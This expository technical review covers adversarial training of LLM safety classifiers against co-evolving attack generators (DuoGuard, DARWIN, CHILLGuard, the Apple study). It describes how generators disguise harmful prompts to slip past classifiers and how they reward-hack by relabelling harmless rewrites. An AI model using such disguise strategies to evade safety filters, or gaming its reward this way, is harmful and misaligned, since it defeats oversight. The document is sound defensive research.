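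DuoGuard's seed data included the training splits of ToxicChat and BeaverTails. Removing test texts from the pool prevents memorisation of those texts, but DuoGuard still learned from texts of the same origin, labelled in much the same way. That is a legitimate way to build a classifier, but it makes the two datasets a poor test of how DuoGuard handles unfamiliar text.

RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts, accounts for more than 7 points of DuoGuard's 11.5-point lead over Llama Guard 3 8B. The seed data contained a lot of toxic comments and hate speech, so DuoGuard may simply have learned a definition of harm closer to the one RTP-LX uses. On the three remaining sets, DuoGuard averages 67.2, slightly behind Llama Guard 3 8B at 69.3, which is still impressive for a model a sixteenth of the size.

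DuoGuard has a lower F1 score on XSTest than both 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard, even though XSTest includes harmless prompts that look dangerous, where harmless rewrites would be expected to help. F1 alone doesn't show whether the shortfall comes from false alarms or misses.

DuoGuard averages between 71.9 and 73.9 in the other three languages, where four of the six test sets are translated from English. Its six German scores average 71.9, compared with 61.3 for Llama Guard 3 8B, although another table in the paper lists DuoGuard's German average as 73.9.

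The first round brought substantial gains in all three non-English languages, with the largest in Spanish and German. By the second round, these two had caught up with French, and all three were closer to English. Deng and colleagues show the gains for each language only in a chart and give exact figures by round only for the overall average.

### Where the gain came from

The paper's pseudocode first updates the generator at the end of round one, so the generator's training can affect results only from round two. The first-round rise from 63.3 to 70.8 therefore did not depend on that training. The four final language averages have a mean of about 73.4, so later rounds added roughly 2.5 points, or 4.1 if the 70.8 covers English alone, which the paper leaves unclear. Either way, most of the improvement came from asking an ordinary language model for rewrites and keeping the ones that the classifier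 got wrong.

Even this gain may have less to do with adversarial selection than with the change in the mix of languages. English made up 81% of the seed data but only 13% of the synthetic texts from round one, which were 35% German, 27% French and 24% Spanish. The whole pool kept all its English seeds, so its English share was higher than 13%. If Deng and colleagues had added as many synthetic texts as there were seeds, English would have made up about 47% of the pool.

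The paper's own experiment with real data suggests that more text in a language can help a great deal, even without a generator. A classifier trained only on the English seeds scored 51.3 on the French translation of OpenAI Moderation. Adding the French seeds raised this to 65.2. The Spanish and German scores also rose, although the paper's text and chart caption give different amounts.

The test with unselected rewrites is some evidence on the other side. Those rewrites presumably also contained plenty of French, Spanish and German, and they added less than a point. But they included rewrites the filters would have removed, and wrong labels could have cancelled the benefit of a better language mix.

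The paper lacks a cleaner control that would add the same number of rewrites, in the same languages and with the same filters, but choose them without regard to the classifier's errors. It also doesn't compare a second round using the trained generator with one using the original generator, which would isolate the value of training the generator. A developer would want that comparison because training the generator takes 16 hours a round.

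Deng and colleagues showed that the data is useful for training models other than the classifier that helped select it. A 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model trained on it got an English average of 75.7, compared with 45.2 for Llama Guard 3 1B, which uses the same base model. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the same data, reached 76.2. So the selected texts probably don't just reflect the quirks of one small classifier. However, these models also trained on the seed data, so the 30-point gap doesn't measure what the rounds added.

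### An outside test

Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *MrGuard*, tested DuoGuard on more languages while evaluating their own multilingual classifier. Across five test collections in English, Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian, DuoGuard had an average F1 score of 63.3 and Llama Guard 3 8B had 66.6. In another group of languages (French, Hindi and Swahili for the RTP-LX collection), DuoGuard averaged 49.9 and Llama Guard 3 8B averaged 66.7.

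This is a hard test for DuoGuard, because its safety training covered only three of those eight languages: English, Spanish and French. But Deng and colleagues say it supports all 29 languages of its base model, and the results give little reason to rely on it in most of them. It did keep its lead over Llama Guard 3 on RTP-LX in the first group, at 61.0 against 45.8.

DuoGuard's score fell from 90.62 to 71.22 when Yang and colleagues also mixed several languages within the same prompt. They chose this change in advance and did not adjust it in response to the classifier's answers. Neither paper tested DuoGuard against an adaptive attacker, who would keep trying other changes.

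Deng and colleagues could have tested their final classifier by freezing it, training their existing generator against it for several more rounds, and counting how many rewrites got past it with their harmful meaning intact. Diao and colleagues' language model did badly in a test of this kind, and DuoGuard's F1 scores don't show whether DuoGuard would do better.

### Retraining and old examples

Deng and colleagues retrain the classifier from scratch in every round, presumably starting from the pretrained Qwen model rather than from random weights. Continuing from the last round's classifier and training it only on the new examples would be faster, but a network trained only on new material tends to lose some of what it learned before. For DuoGuard, this would save at most 10 of 74 hours, which seems too little to justify that risk. The time saved would matter more for a classifier with many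 billions of parameters, or for a team that wants a round every day.

Continuing might have an advantage in co-evolution because a continued classifier's weaknesses probably stay closer to its predecessor's, so the generator's training would be less out of date. It is unclear whether this benefits the final classifier, since weaknesses that shift more between rounds also expose the training to a wider range of errors.

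DuoGuard's pool only grows, which helps prevent the cycling seen in Dalvi and colleagues' spam game. But mislabelled rewrites also stay in the pool, and a small batch of new attacks has little weight among two million seeds. Replacing old synthetic texts with new ones would focus training on current weaknesses but could reopen old ones. A developer could also keep everything and train on recent examples more often, or re-score old rewrites with a better judge before each round. Deng and colleagues did not compare these options.

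### Changing the prompt instead of the weights

The developer can also improve the generator by rewriting its instructions, without changing its weights. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) did this in *Fence* at the bank JPMorgan Chase to build small classifiers for particular applications. One classifier detected attempts to manipulate a search engine for financial reports, and another detected off-topic questions to a cash-management chatbot.

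Their generator is a language model that receives a few harmless queries from real users and a definition of what the classifier should catch. It either writes new violating queries or alters real ones. A second language model, the discriminator, then sees one real and one synthetic query, decides which is which and explains why. The system summarises the features that exposed synthetic queries and those that misled the discriminator. A third model uses this summary to revise the generator's prompt.

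The researchers first tried to improve the discriminator's prompt along with the generator's, but it drifted from its task. All the synthetic queries were harmful and all the real ones harmless, so the discriminator could easily spot the synthetic query by looking for harm. After one revision, the prompt for an expert in "real and synthetic data" had become a prompt for a "content safety expert" searching for malicious content. This would have rewarded the generator for hiding the harm rather than for realistic wording, so the researchers froze the discriminator and revised only the generator's prompt.

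The classifier that Lakara and colleagues wanted to build has no part in this loop and trains only once, on the finished data. Fence therefore isn't co-evolution. Its generator learns to write realistic queries, whether or not they expose the classifier's weaknesses. Realism still helps, because a classifier trained on only real harmless queries and synthetic harmful ones could otherwise score well in training by detecting machine-written text.

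The researchers measured the benefit by comparing the full process with a single pass through the generator, testing on real, human-labelled queries. They used macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless texts.

| Task | Single pass, macro F1 | Full process, macro F1 | Single pass, accuracy | Full process, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic questions | 0.45 | 0.66 | 73% | 76% |
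| Manipulation attempts | 0.86 | 0.92 | 92% | 95% |

The off-topic test had 154 acceptable queries and 46 off-topic ones. A classifier that let everything through would get 77% accuracy and a macro F1 of about 0.44, so the single-pass version was practically useless, while the full version caught at least some of the off-topic queries. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were so few off-topic queries. The manipulation test was larger, with 114 harmful queries out of 581, and the gain was smaller.

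Revising a prompt makes sense when data is scarce or the generator is a commercial model whose weights the developer can't change. Fence's training sets held only 500 to 1,000 queries. A person can also read the revised prompt to see what changed. Training the weights, as in DuoGuard, can shift the generator towards errors that are hard to describe in an instruction, but it needs many pairs and much more computation. No experiment here compares the two methods on the same task, so the choice depends mostly on what the developer has available.

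### When to stop

Fence stops after a set number of revisions, or earlier if the model that revises the prompt predicts that further changes would help little. This rule takes little compute, but it relies on that model's prediction rather than on a measurement of the classifier.

DuoGuard's convergence theorem can't be used to decide when to stop training, because its conditions don't hold at the β used in training. A low share of rewrites that fool the classifier is an ambiguous signal to stop, since the share drops when the classifier improves but also when the generator repeats itself or falls too far behind the classifier. Fewer successful rewrites also mean fewer preference pairs, so a weak generator has less to learn from.

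The better signal is performance on texts that came from neither the seeds nor the generator. The developer would set aside such texts before round one, measure unsafe recall and benign pass rate on them after each round, and stop when another 74 hours no longer produces a useful improvement. These texts have to be separate from the final test set, because choosing the best round by its test scores inflates those scores. By this standard, DuoGuard's first round was clearly worthwhile on the reported averages, and justifying a third would require evidence that the second had done more than even out performance across languages.

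## Keeping generated labels true and the generator useful

Adversarial training helps only if the texts that fool the classifier are labeled correctly. A generator rewarded for the classifier's errors can get that reward by turning a harmful seed into a harmless prompt, which is much easier than writing a harmful prompt that looks harmless. The classifier correctly passes the harmless prompt, but the program compares that answer with the seed's "harmful" label, records a miss, and rewards the generator.

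Reward hacking occurs when the generator raises its score without doing the task the score was supposed to measure. It fills the training data with rewrites that no longer fit the label inherited from their seed, a problem called label drift. DuoGuard's harm score is meant to catch such rewrites. Similarly, *DARWIN* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the rewrite keeps the original harmful intent. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) only instructs its rewriter to stay faithful to the seed's intent, which helps but doesn't change which texts score highest.

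### Four examples, two wrong labels

Suppose a round produces these four rewrites, and the classifier gets all of them wrong according to the seeds' labels:

| Rewrite | Seed's label | Correct label | Classifier's probability of harm | Loss under the seed's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What could I slip next door's dog to keep it quiet for good? | Harmful | Harmful | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Which foods are poisonous to dogs? | Harmful | Harmless | 0.05 | 3.00 |
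| Which garden plants should I keep my dog away from? | Harmful | Harmless | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| How do I get rid of moles when I have a dog? | Harmless | Harmless | 0.60 | 0.92 |

If the generator's reward is the classifier's loss, the question about garden plants gets more than four times the reward of the one real miss. The two drifted questions also make up 79% of the loss that the next classifier will be trained to reduce.

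A simple rule that flags any question about what could poison a dog fits all four seed labels. If the labels were correct, that rule would fail on the second and third questions, and the classifier would have to learn the difference between protecting a dog and hurting one. A classifier trained on the batch as it stands may well flag an owner's question about whether the lily her puppy just ate is dangerous. Drift from a harmless seed causes the opposite error, teaching the classifier to pass harmful text.

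Improving the classifier increases the generator's reward for cheating and reduces its reward for finding a real miss. If the classifier correctly lowers its probability of harm for the garden plants question from 0.02 to 0.001, the reward for that question rises from 3.9 to 6.9. If it correctly raises its probability for the real miss from 0.40 to 0.80, the reward for that question falls from 0.92 to 0.22.

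### The Apple study

In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem at Apple. Their classifier had 300 million parameters and their generator had 7 billion. They first trained the classifier on cleaned data from three public collections, ToxicChat, WildGuard and SALAD-Bench, and then added three stages.

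In the first stage, they measured the classifier's loss on every training example, discarded the 20% with the highest loss as probable errors, and kept the remaining examples with above-average loss. They fine-tuned the generator on these "hard but learnable" texts, had it write 10,000 new ones, and trained the classifier on the result. In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning: the generator wrote texts, each was scored by the classifier's loss, and the generator shifted towards the kinds that scored well. It then wrote another 10,000 texts for the classifier. The third stage was a second pass of reinforcement learning.

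| Classifier, tested on ToxicChat | F1 | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned data only | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| After fine-tuning the generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| After a second pass | 0.470 | 0.694 |

The two measures conflict on the first stage because F1 depends on the threshold, while the area depends only on how the classifier ranks the texts. For example, a classifier might score three harmful texts 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40 and two harmless ones 0.45 and 0.10. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches two of the three harmful texts with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.80. After retraining, it scores the harmful texts 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 and the harmless ones 0.70 and 0.65. The area rises from 0.92 to 1 because every harmful text now ranks above every harmless one. But at 0.5 the classifier flags all five texts, so F1 falls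 to 0.75, though raising the threshold to 0.8 would bring it to 1.

Something similar probably happened at Apple. HarmBench, another of the test sets, contains only harmful prompts, so its F1 scores can be converted into recall. Recall on HarmBench rose from about 72% to 78% after the first stage, as would be expected if the classifier's scores had generally risen. A new threshold might therefore have recovered much of the lost F1 on ToxicChat. It would have helped less after the second pass, when the area under the curve had fallen below its starting value and the ranking itself had got worse.

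Ilin and colleagues were surprised by the lack of improvement and read the generated texts. They found that the generator was writing unsafe texts under the safe label and safe texts under the unsafe one. One of the "safe" prompts they print asks for a way to manipulate people into thinking something is happening. Another, "Can you show me how to do it myself?", can't be labelled without knowing what "it" is. The same process also produced useful texts, such as a "safe" prompt that asks about the causes of mass shootings for a history project, which is harmless and the sort of example a classifier needs.

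Reward hacking can't explain the whole table, though. The biggest single fall in F1, from 0.686 to 0.572, came at the fine-tuning stage, which used no reward. A shift in the scores could have caused it. So could mislabelled examples that remained after the 20% cut, since the generator trained on texts chosen for their high loss.

The paper's summary is much more positive, claiming that the proposed approaches surpassed previous results on ToxicChat, HarmBench and WildGuard. On ToxicChat, the earlier result it cites had an F1 of 0.669 and an area of 0.755. The classifier trained on cleaned data beats only the F1, and the one trained after generator fine-tuning beats only the area. A different classifier beats both, with an F1 of 0.77 and an area of 0.79, but this gain came from a filter that kept only synthetic texts resembling real ToxicChat examples, not from adversarial training.

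The HarmBench comparison is doubtful. In a test with only harmful prompts, every flag is correct, so the area under the precision-recall curve has to be 1. The earlier result is listed with an area of 0.90, so it must come from a different version of the test. On WildGuard, F1 reached 0.848, compared with 0.758 for the earlier result, but a classifier trained only on the original data, without synthetic texts, had already scored 0.829.

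So the study is decent evidence for small classifiers and careful data cleaning. It also provides evidence, from one test set, against reinforcement learning with the classifier's loss as the only reward.

### When the generator collapses

A generator can also stop producing usable text. The Apple paper gives examples such as comments about computer code that repeatedly call it "a bit of a hack", a row of asterisks, and long runs of the word "and". It distinguishes gradual decay, in which the generator moves too far from the model it started as, from sudden collapse caused by very large updates, though the output looks the same in both cases.

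Ilin and colleagues saw less constrained forms of reinforcement learning collapse quickly when the rewards lacked diversity. If every text in a batch gets about the same reward, the rewards contain almost no information about which texts are better. A simple method then reinforces whatever the generator happened to write, so phrases that came up often by chance become more common.

The Apple method subtracts the batch's average reward from each reward and divides by the spread. This limits the size of the updates but can magnify small differences. Rewards of 2.29, 2.30 and 2.31 become −1.2, 0 and 1.2, just as rewards of 1, 2 and 3 would, so differences that are mostly noise affect the generator as much as real ones. A developer should therefore monitor the spread of the raw rewards.

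The divergence penalty discourages collapse because the reference model would almost never write a row of asterisks. At β = 0.01, the penalty for the improbable 50-token prompt from the earlier calculation is only about as large as the reward for one confident mistake. At β = 0.1, the penalty is ten times as large. The Apple paper measures divergence from the previous iteration's generator, so the penalty limits how far the generator moves in each iteration but not how far it moves over several. This may have contributed to the poor second pass, although the study didn't test it.

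However, a divergence penalty will not stop label drift. "Which garden plants should I keep my dog away from?" is fluent, ordinary English that the reference model would readily generate.

A generator can also write fluently but settle on a few kinds of rewrite that work, a problem that *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes as strategy collapse. The paper sorts attacks into a grid of 12 risk categories and 10 styles, and measures how evenly the generator uses the 120 cells as entropy divided by its maximum. A generator that uses only four cells, equally often, scores log 4 / log 120, or 0.29. Rewarding varied wording doesn't prevent strategy collapse, because the generator can rephrase the same trick indefinitely. *DACE* instead gives a bonus for attacks in neglected cells, halved if the attack fails, and reports broader coverage as a result. However, the generator declares which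 cell each attack belongs to, so someone has to check that the declarations are true.

### Making the reward depend on the label

The most direct remedy for reward hacking is to reward the generator only when the label is correct. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a different task, detecting claims that the supplied documents don't support. The generator writes an unsupported answer to a question, and the detector tries ten times to catch it. The generator's reward is the share of tries that fail, but it gets zero if all ten fail, because an example that the detector never gets right may be impossible to learn from.

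With this reward alone, the generator can earn it by writing a correct answer, because the detector will usually call the answer supported and that counts as a failure to catch it. So a response earns the reward only if it lacks the known correct answer or names a person, place or other entity found in neither the question nor the documents. The generator then learned to refuse or answer vaguely. Such responses meet the first condition, so the researchers added a penalty for them.

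They tested each part on 500 held-out questions and checked ten of the resulting answers by hand:

| Version | Really unsupported | Answers kept for training |
|---|---|---|
| Gates and penalty | 90% | 91 of 500 |
| Gates only | 70% | 277 of 500 |
| Penalty only | 0% | 500 of 500 |
| Neither | 0% | 500 of 500 |

Ten answers are very few. Nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 55% and nearly 100%, so the hand check can't separate 90% from 70%. It can separate 90% from 0%, and the gates clearly matter. (The paper also lists an average reward of 1.000 without gates, but its formula allows at most 0.9 with ten tries, so this comparison must have calculated the reward differently.)

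The gates reject four-fifths of the output, but the rest seems to be useful. In a separate test across 11 sets of claims, the detector's average F1 rose from 82.5 to 83.8 after one round and 84.4 after two. With a generator that never learned, it reached 83.3 and then fell to 73.6, below where it started, though this is only one comparison.

Code security allows an even stricter check. In *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026), an attacker hides a weakness in a program. The attacker gets no reward for making the defender wrong unless the program still works and a real exploit succeeds.

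Safety classifiers have no equivalent check. A factual question has a correct answer and an exploit either runs or doesn't, but deciding whether a prompt is harmful takes judgement. The results are good evidence that gates stop this kind of cheating when the check is reliable, but they don't measure how reliable a check on harm would be.

### Difficulty levels and an adjustable penalty

*CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts DuoGuard's method to build a Chinese safety classifier. It keeps the four preference levels but replaces the harm score with a quality grade from 1 to 5, given by the original version of the generator. Rewrites that fool the classifier and score at least 3 rank highest. If a seed has no such rewrite, a low-quality one that fools the classifier can still rank above a high-quality one that doesn't. The method excludes only pairs in which both rewrites are low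 quality.

This is less strict than DuoGuard, where a rewrite that failed the harm score could never win. The grade also measures general quality, so a well-written rewrite that has lost its harmful meaning could still get a high grade.

CHILLGuard's other change is to the divergence penalty, which varies from batch to batch:

$$\beta_M=\beta\,\frac{\sigma(\bar R_{\text{batch}})}{\sigma(\bar R)}$$

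Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The two averages measure how strongly the generator already favours the winning rewrites, in the current batch and over training so far. If the averages are 1 and 0.5, β rises from 0.1 to about 0.117. The generator therefore changes less on batches it already handles well than on difficult ones.

The study compared versions of the classifier by F1 on its own test set:

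| Classifier size | Seed data only | One round | Two rounds, fixed penalty | Two rounds, adjustable penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 63.8 | 77.4 | 72.6 | 82.7 |
| 4 billion | 79.9 | 85.5 | 88.5 | 89.4 |
| 8 billion | 78.9 | 84.4 | 88.9 | 89.8 |

The adjustable penalty improves the smallest classifier by 10 points and the others by about 1 point. With the fixed penalty, the smallest classifier performed worse after two rounds than after one. The study does not compare results with and without the difficulty levels, so the levels' contribution is unknown.

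The examples that Yu and colleagues chose to showcase the adjusted generator suggest that its labels may be unreliable. One seed is a request for a passage stereotyping Muslims as terrorists. The generator rewrites it as a request to analyze how modern media stereotype a religious group and so feed prejudice, which is a reasonable question for a media studies class. A seed about selling drugs at work becomes a remark that handling private matters without colleagues noticing takes some finesse. The paper presents these rewrites as better-disguised harmful prompts, but the first is surely no longer harmful, and the second probably isn't either.

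### Discarding the highest losses

Dropping the examples with the highest loss takes little compute and doesn't require a judge. In the batch of four, it would remove the question about garden plants first and the one about poisonous foods next. But a high loss can mean either a wrong label or a real and serious miss by the classifier. A 20% cut therefore removes too few examples when the generator mislabels many of them, and it removes the best ones otherwise.

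Ilin and colleagues didn't test their 20% rule separately, but they tested a more careful version on their original training data. It adds a term to the classifier's objective that spreads out the losses until suspect examples form a separate cluster. Removing that cluster raised F1 on all four test sets, including from 0.492 to 0.589 on ToxicChat, though the area under the curve fell slightly on two of them. The similarity filter produced a larger gain on ToxicChat, raising F1 from 0.55 to 0.77. However, it compared synthetic texts with real examples from ToxicChat, so it was partly fitting the data to the test. A filter of this kind would also tend to reject attacks unlike anything seen before.

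### Judges with the same blind spot

A separate judging model can check the meaning of each rewrite, which loss doesn't measure. It helps most when its mistakes differ from the classifier's. Pahwa and colleagues point out that models from the same family tend to make the same errors, and they evaluate their jailbreak classifier with a different judge from the one they used in training.

Suppose a round produces 100 harmful rewrites that the classifier passes. A judge that mislabels a random 10% of harmful texts as harmless will discard about 10 of them as drifted. A judge with the classifier's weaknesses might discard 60, including most of those that would be most useful for training the classifier. The remaining 40 all have correct labels, so an audit of the training data finds nothing wrong. A developer should also have people read a sample of the discarded rewrites, because that is where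 the judge's mistakes are visible.

Using the judge to assign labels is worse than using it to filter, because the 60 texts enter the pool labeled harmless and the next classifier learns to pass them with more confidence. If the same judge also labels the test set, the test counts those passes as correct.

The Apple team's judging procedure carries some of this risk. It takes a majority vote among several language models and drops any text labelled harmful that the majority doesn't classify as harmful, however unsure the models are. It drops a text labelled harmless only when the models confidently disagree with the label. Subtle harmful texts are therefore the most likely to be dropped.

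In CHILLGuard, four language models vote on the labels of the seed data and the test set, and a fifth breaks ties. One of the four is a Qwen3 model, from the same family as the classifier, and it is also the "independent" judge of whether the adjusted generator produces better rewrites. Using several model families should reduce shared errors, but the paper describes no such vote on the rewrites generated during training, where the drift appeared.

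Yu and colleagues had three trained annotators independently label 1,000 prompts, and the models' vote matched the annotators' consensus 86.4% of the time. Most of the disagreements were over obscure, evasive prompts, the kind that adversarial training is meant to produce. If the same rate holds throughout the test set, about 7,000 of its 51,745 labels differ from what people would say, which makes small differences in F1 hard to interpret. The largest version of the classifier also beat the best existing classifier by more than 9 points on each of two public Chinese test sets, so its advantage doesn't come only from agreeing with the models that voted.

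An audit needn't be large to be useful, but ten examples aren't enough. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of ten has a 35% chance of containing no errors. A random sample of 100 estimates the error rate to within about 6 percentage points. Reading 100 short prompts takes an afternoon at most, which is probably less work than any other step in the round.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Correction |
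|---|---|---|---|
| More rewrites fool the classifier, but it does worse on texts labelled by people | Label drift | Have people label the rewrites that earned the most reward | Withhold the reward unless the label holds, and remove drifted texts |
| F1 falls while the area under the precision-recall curve rises | The scores have moved relative to the threshold | Recalculate F1 at other thresholds on validation data | Choose a new threshold |
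| Repeated phrases, stray symbols or near-identical rewrites | Generator collapse | Measure duplicates, the spread of raw rewards and the divergence from a fixed reference | Return to an earlier generator and use smaller updates or a stronger penalty |
| Fluent rewrites that all use the same trick | Strategy collapse | Count rewrites by risk category and style | Reward neglected categories and styles |
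| Audits of the training data look clean, but people keep finding misses | The judge shares the classifier's blind spot | Have people read a sample of the discarded rewrites | Add a judge from another model family and send disputed texts to people |

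## Checking whether co-evolution beats a fixed set of attacks

Even with correct labels and a varied generator, co-evolution takes far more work than collecting attacks once and training on them. To find out whether the extra work pays, a builder should train two classifiers that differ only in where their attacks come from. One trains on attacks chosen in advance, the other on attacks regenerated against the current classifier. The starting model, seed examples, label checks, number of training texts and number of tries the generator gets should all be the same. (Deng and colleagues ran no such control for DuoGuard.)

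Co-evolution will probably give different results from a fixed set of attacks, because fixed attacks can become less useful as the classifier learns. Suppose a builder collects 500 disguised harmful prompts, all of which fool the starting classifier. After training on the first 100, the classifier may already get 300 of the other 400 right, so training on those 300 would add little. None of the 400 was written to exploit the classifier's remaining weaknesses.

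Training against attacks that adapt to the model can work much better than training against a fixed set when the model is simple. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) tested this on logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier that works on numbers. One version trained on ten altered copies of the data, all computed against a single frozen model, while the other trained on alterations recomputed as it learned. At the higher of two attack strengths, new attacks aimed at each finished model succeeded 32.2% of the time against the first and 1.6% against the second. The gap may well be smaller for text, because an attacker can calculate the most damaging change to a set of numbers but not to a sentence.

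A fair comparison also requires fixed attacks that work. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) used a fixed pool of jailbreaks, some of which failed even against models without the new training. The researchers generated replacements until they had working attacks for more than 90% of the training requests. Without this step, a comparison could favour regenerated attacks because many of the fixed ones never worked.

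### How DARWIN trains its classifier

*DARWIN*, by Qi, Wu and colleagues at Zhejiang University and three other Chinese institutions, comes closest to the comparison a builder needs. The researchers trained Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, an existing safety classifier, for 20 more rounds. They call this training "online", but all of it happens before release.

DARWIN's generator is an ordinary language model whose weights never change. It disguises prompts using strategies from a pool that grows from 50 to 200. New strategies come from public sources and from combining or altering old ones. A strategy enters the pool only if it differs enough from those already there and succeeds at least 80% of the time against a small language model reserved for this test.

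The current classifier affects the attacks in two ways. First, when a disguise fails, the generator adds another on top, using a record of which strategies have worked after which others that is updated with each result. Second, a language model uses the failures to revise the strategies behind them, and the revised versions must pass the same entry tests.

The generator disguises each prompt by rewriting it up to 20 times, stopping at the first rewrite that the classifier gets wrong. If all 20 fail, the last one still goes into training, whereas DuoGuard discards texts that its classifier gets right. Another language model removes rewrites that have changed the task or the label.

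The classifier then trains on both the disguised prompt *x̃* and the original *x*, which share the label *y*:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The researchers set λ to 1, so the two terms count equally. If the classifier gives a harmful prompt a 0.9 probability of harm in its original form and 0.2 when disguised, the losses are 0.11 and 1.61. Training therefore focuses mostly on correcting the disguised version. But if that correction lowered the original's probability to 0.5, the original's loss would rise to 0.69, which discourages the classifier from forgetting how to recognize plain harmful requests.

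Each round of DARWIN uses 500 texts: 25 disguised harmful prompts, 225 disguised harmless ones and the 250 originals. Over 20 rounds, that is 10,000 texts, of which only 500 are disguised harmful prompts. DuoGuard's pool held about two million texts before its first round. DARWIN can use so few because it starts from a trained safety classifier and, in each round, continues training the previous version instead of retraining from scratch.

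The attacker is strong enough to be useful. Within 60 tries, it got 99.7% of HarmBench's requests past the original Qwen3Guard, compared with 84.2% for the best of six other attack methods. Part of its strength comes from ideas that other people had already published. When the researchers stopped it from collecting outside strategies, its success rate fell to 87.5%, a larger drop than from removing any other component.

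### The matched comparison

Qi and colleagues trained four other versions of the classifier with the same budget and number of examples. They measured average unsafe recall on nine public sets of harmful prompts.

| Version | Source of the attacks | Average unsafe recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, before this training | None | 84.7% |
| Static adversarial training | Fixed texts from the final attacker, with 200 strategies | 89.6% |
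| Fixed attacker, 100 strategies | New texts during training, unchanging pool | 90.3% |
| Fixed attacker, 200 strategies | New texts during training, unchanging pool | 92.5% |
| No feedback from the classifier | New texts during training, growing pool | 91.7% |
| Full co-evolution | New texts during training, growing pool and feedback | 95.0% |

The classifier trained with full co-evolution missed 5.0% of harmful prompts, about half the 10.4% missed with static training. Static training still lowered the original classifier's miss rate by 4.9 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for the fixed attacker with 200 strategies and 10.3 for full co-evolution.

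The static version and the 200-strategy fixed attacker draw on the same strategies, so the 2.9-point gap between them suggests how much it helps to write new texts against the current classifier. *IH-Challenge* (2026), which trains language models to follow the higher-priority instruction when two conflict, explains how a fixed attacker can stay useful. Its attacker tests each message on the current model and gets feedback, so the attacks become harder as the model improves.

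Feedback from the classifier seems to matter more than growing the pool. The growing pool did 3.3 points better with feedback than without it. Without feedback, it did slightly worse than a pool that had all 200 strategies from the start.

However, the static version and the 200-strategy fixed attacker both rely on co-evolution, because the full process produced the final pool of strategies. A builder who had never run that process would have to find 200 good strategies elsewhere, and might get less from them. The comparison therefore favors fixed attacks in this respect. For a builder who already has a good pool, regenerating the texts is the obvious next step, since it is simpler than evolving the strategies and gave about three-quarters of the total gain.

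The comparison's biggest weakness is that it reports only unsafe recall. Lowering a threshold also raises recall but causes more false alarms, and some of DARWIN's versions may similarly flag more of both safe and unsafe content. A better comparison would set each version's threshold to give the same benign pass rate on validation data, then compare recall. As a related safeguard, Pahwa and colleagues train their jailbreak classifier under a limit on false positives.

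*DARWIN* also reports no repeated runs or confidence intervals, and lists a single random seed for its classifier. The seed affects, for example, the order of the training examples, so a different one could change the scores. By contrast, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which trains an attacking and a defending language model together, ran each version of its method with three seeds and the same 300 training steps. The full method was the safest on average and varied least between seeds. In DARWIN's comparison, the 5.4-point gap between static training and full co-evolution is more likely to remain if the experiment is repeated than the 2.5-point gap between the best fixed attacker and full co-evolution, but without repeated runs we can't tell how much either gap would change.

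### Attacks left out of training

A classifier could do well by learning the strategies in the pool without getting better at recognising harm. To test for this, the researchers grouped attacks by how they work rather than by their wording, and kept whole families out of the attacker's development and the classifier's training for every version compared. They then applied 30 strategies from these families to 100 harmful requests that were also held out.

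These attacks fooled the classifier saved at the 50-strategy stage 54% of the time and the final classifier 26% of the time. The final rate was 38% for the version without feedback and 49% for one trained with a fixed pool of 50 strategies. Full co-evolution therefore made the classifier better at resisting unfamiliar attacks, and this is better evidence for the method than the recall scores.

The 49% is a weak baseline, though, because that version had a quarter as many strategies. The test leaves out both the static version and the fixed attacker with 200 strategies, so it can't show how much of the improvement a large fixed pool would have produced. The 12-point difference between training with and without feedback is more informative.

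The test set could hold up to 3,000 prompts, but they come from only 30 strategies, and prompts that share a strategy tend to succeed or fail together. A different choice of strategies could therefore change the result by much more than ordinary sampling error, which is small with that many prompts.

The attacker also tries each prompt only once and can't revise it after a failure. So 26% is the share of prepared prompts that get through, and an attacker who kept trying would succeed more often.

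### Attackers and classifiers from different stages

To see how a classifier does against attackers that adapt, a tester can save both sides at several stages and run every attacker against every classifier. Here are some invented attack success rates:

| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 60% | 30% | 15% |
| Attacker 2 | 80% | 60% | 35% |
| Attacker 3 | 90% | 80% | 60% |

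Each row shows the classifier improving against one attacker, and each column shows attackers improving against one classifier. At every stage, attackers succeed 60% of the time against the classifier from that stage. Reporting only the top row would make Classifier 3 look four times as safe as Classifier 1, even though each classifier fails equally often against the attacker from its own stage.

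If the developer releases Classifier 3 and freezes it, it will next face Attacker 4, which isn't in the table. The best available guide is that both earlier classifiers scored 80% against attackers one stage newer.

Qi and colleagues saved the attacker and the classifier at seven stages, as the number of attack strategies grew from 50 to 200, and ran all 49 pairings on HarmBench with up to 60 tries per request. Later attackers did better against earlier classifiers, and later classifiers resisted earlier attackers better. The paper's text quotes the result of one pairing, in which the attacker with 150 strategies succeeded on 84% of requests against the classifier from the 50-strategy stage.

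That classifier had stopped learning while the attacker gained another 100 strategies, so the 84% shows how exposed a frozen classifier can be to later attacks. Measuring how much the extra strategies helped would also require the 50-strategy attacker's success rate against the same classifier. The 84% doesn't measure how well the final classifier resists attacks either. Anyone thinking of using that classifier would most need to know the final attacker's success rate against it, but the text gives no result for an attacker and classifier from the same stage.

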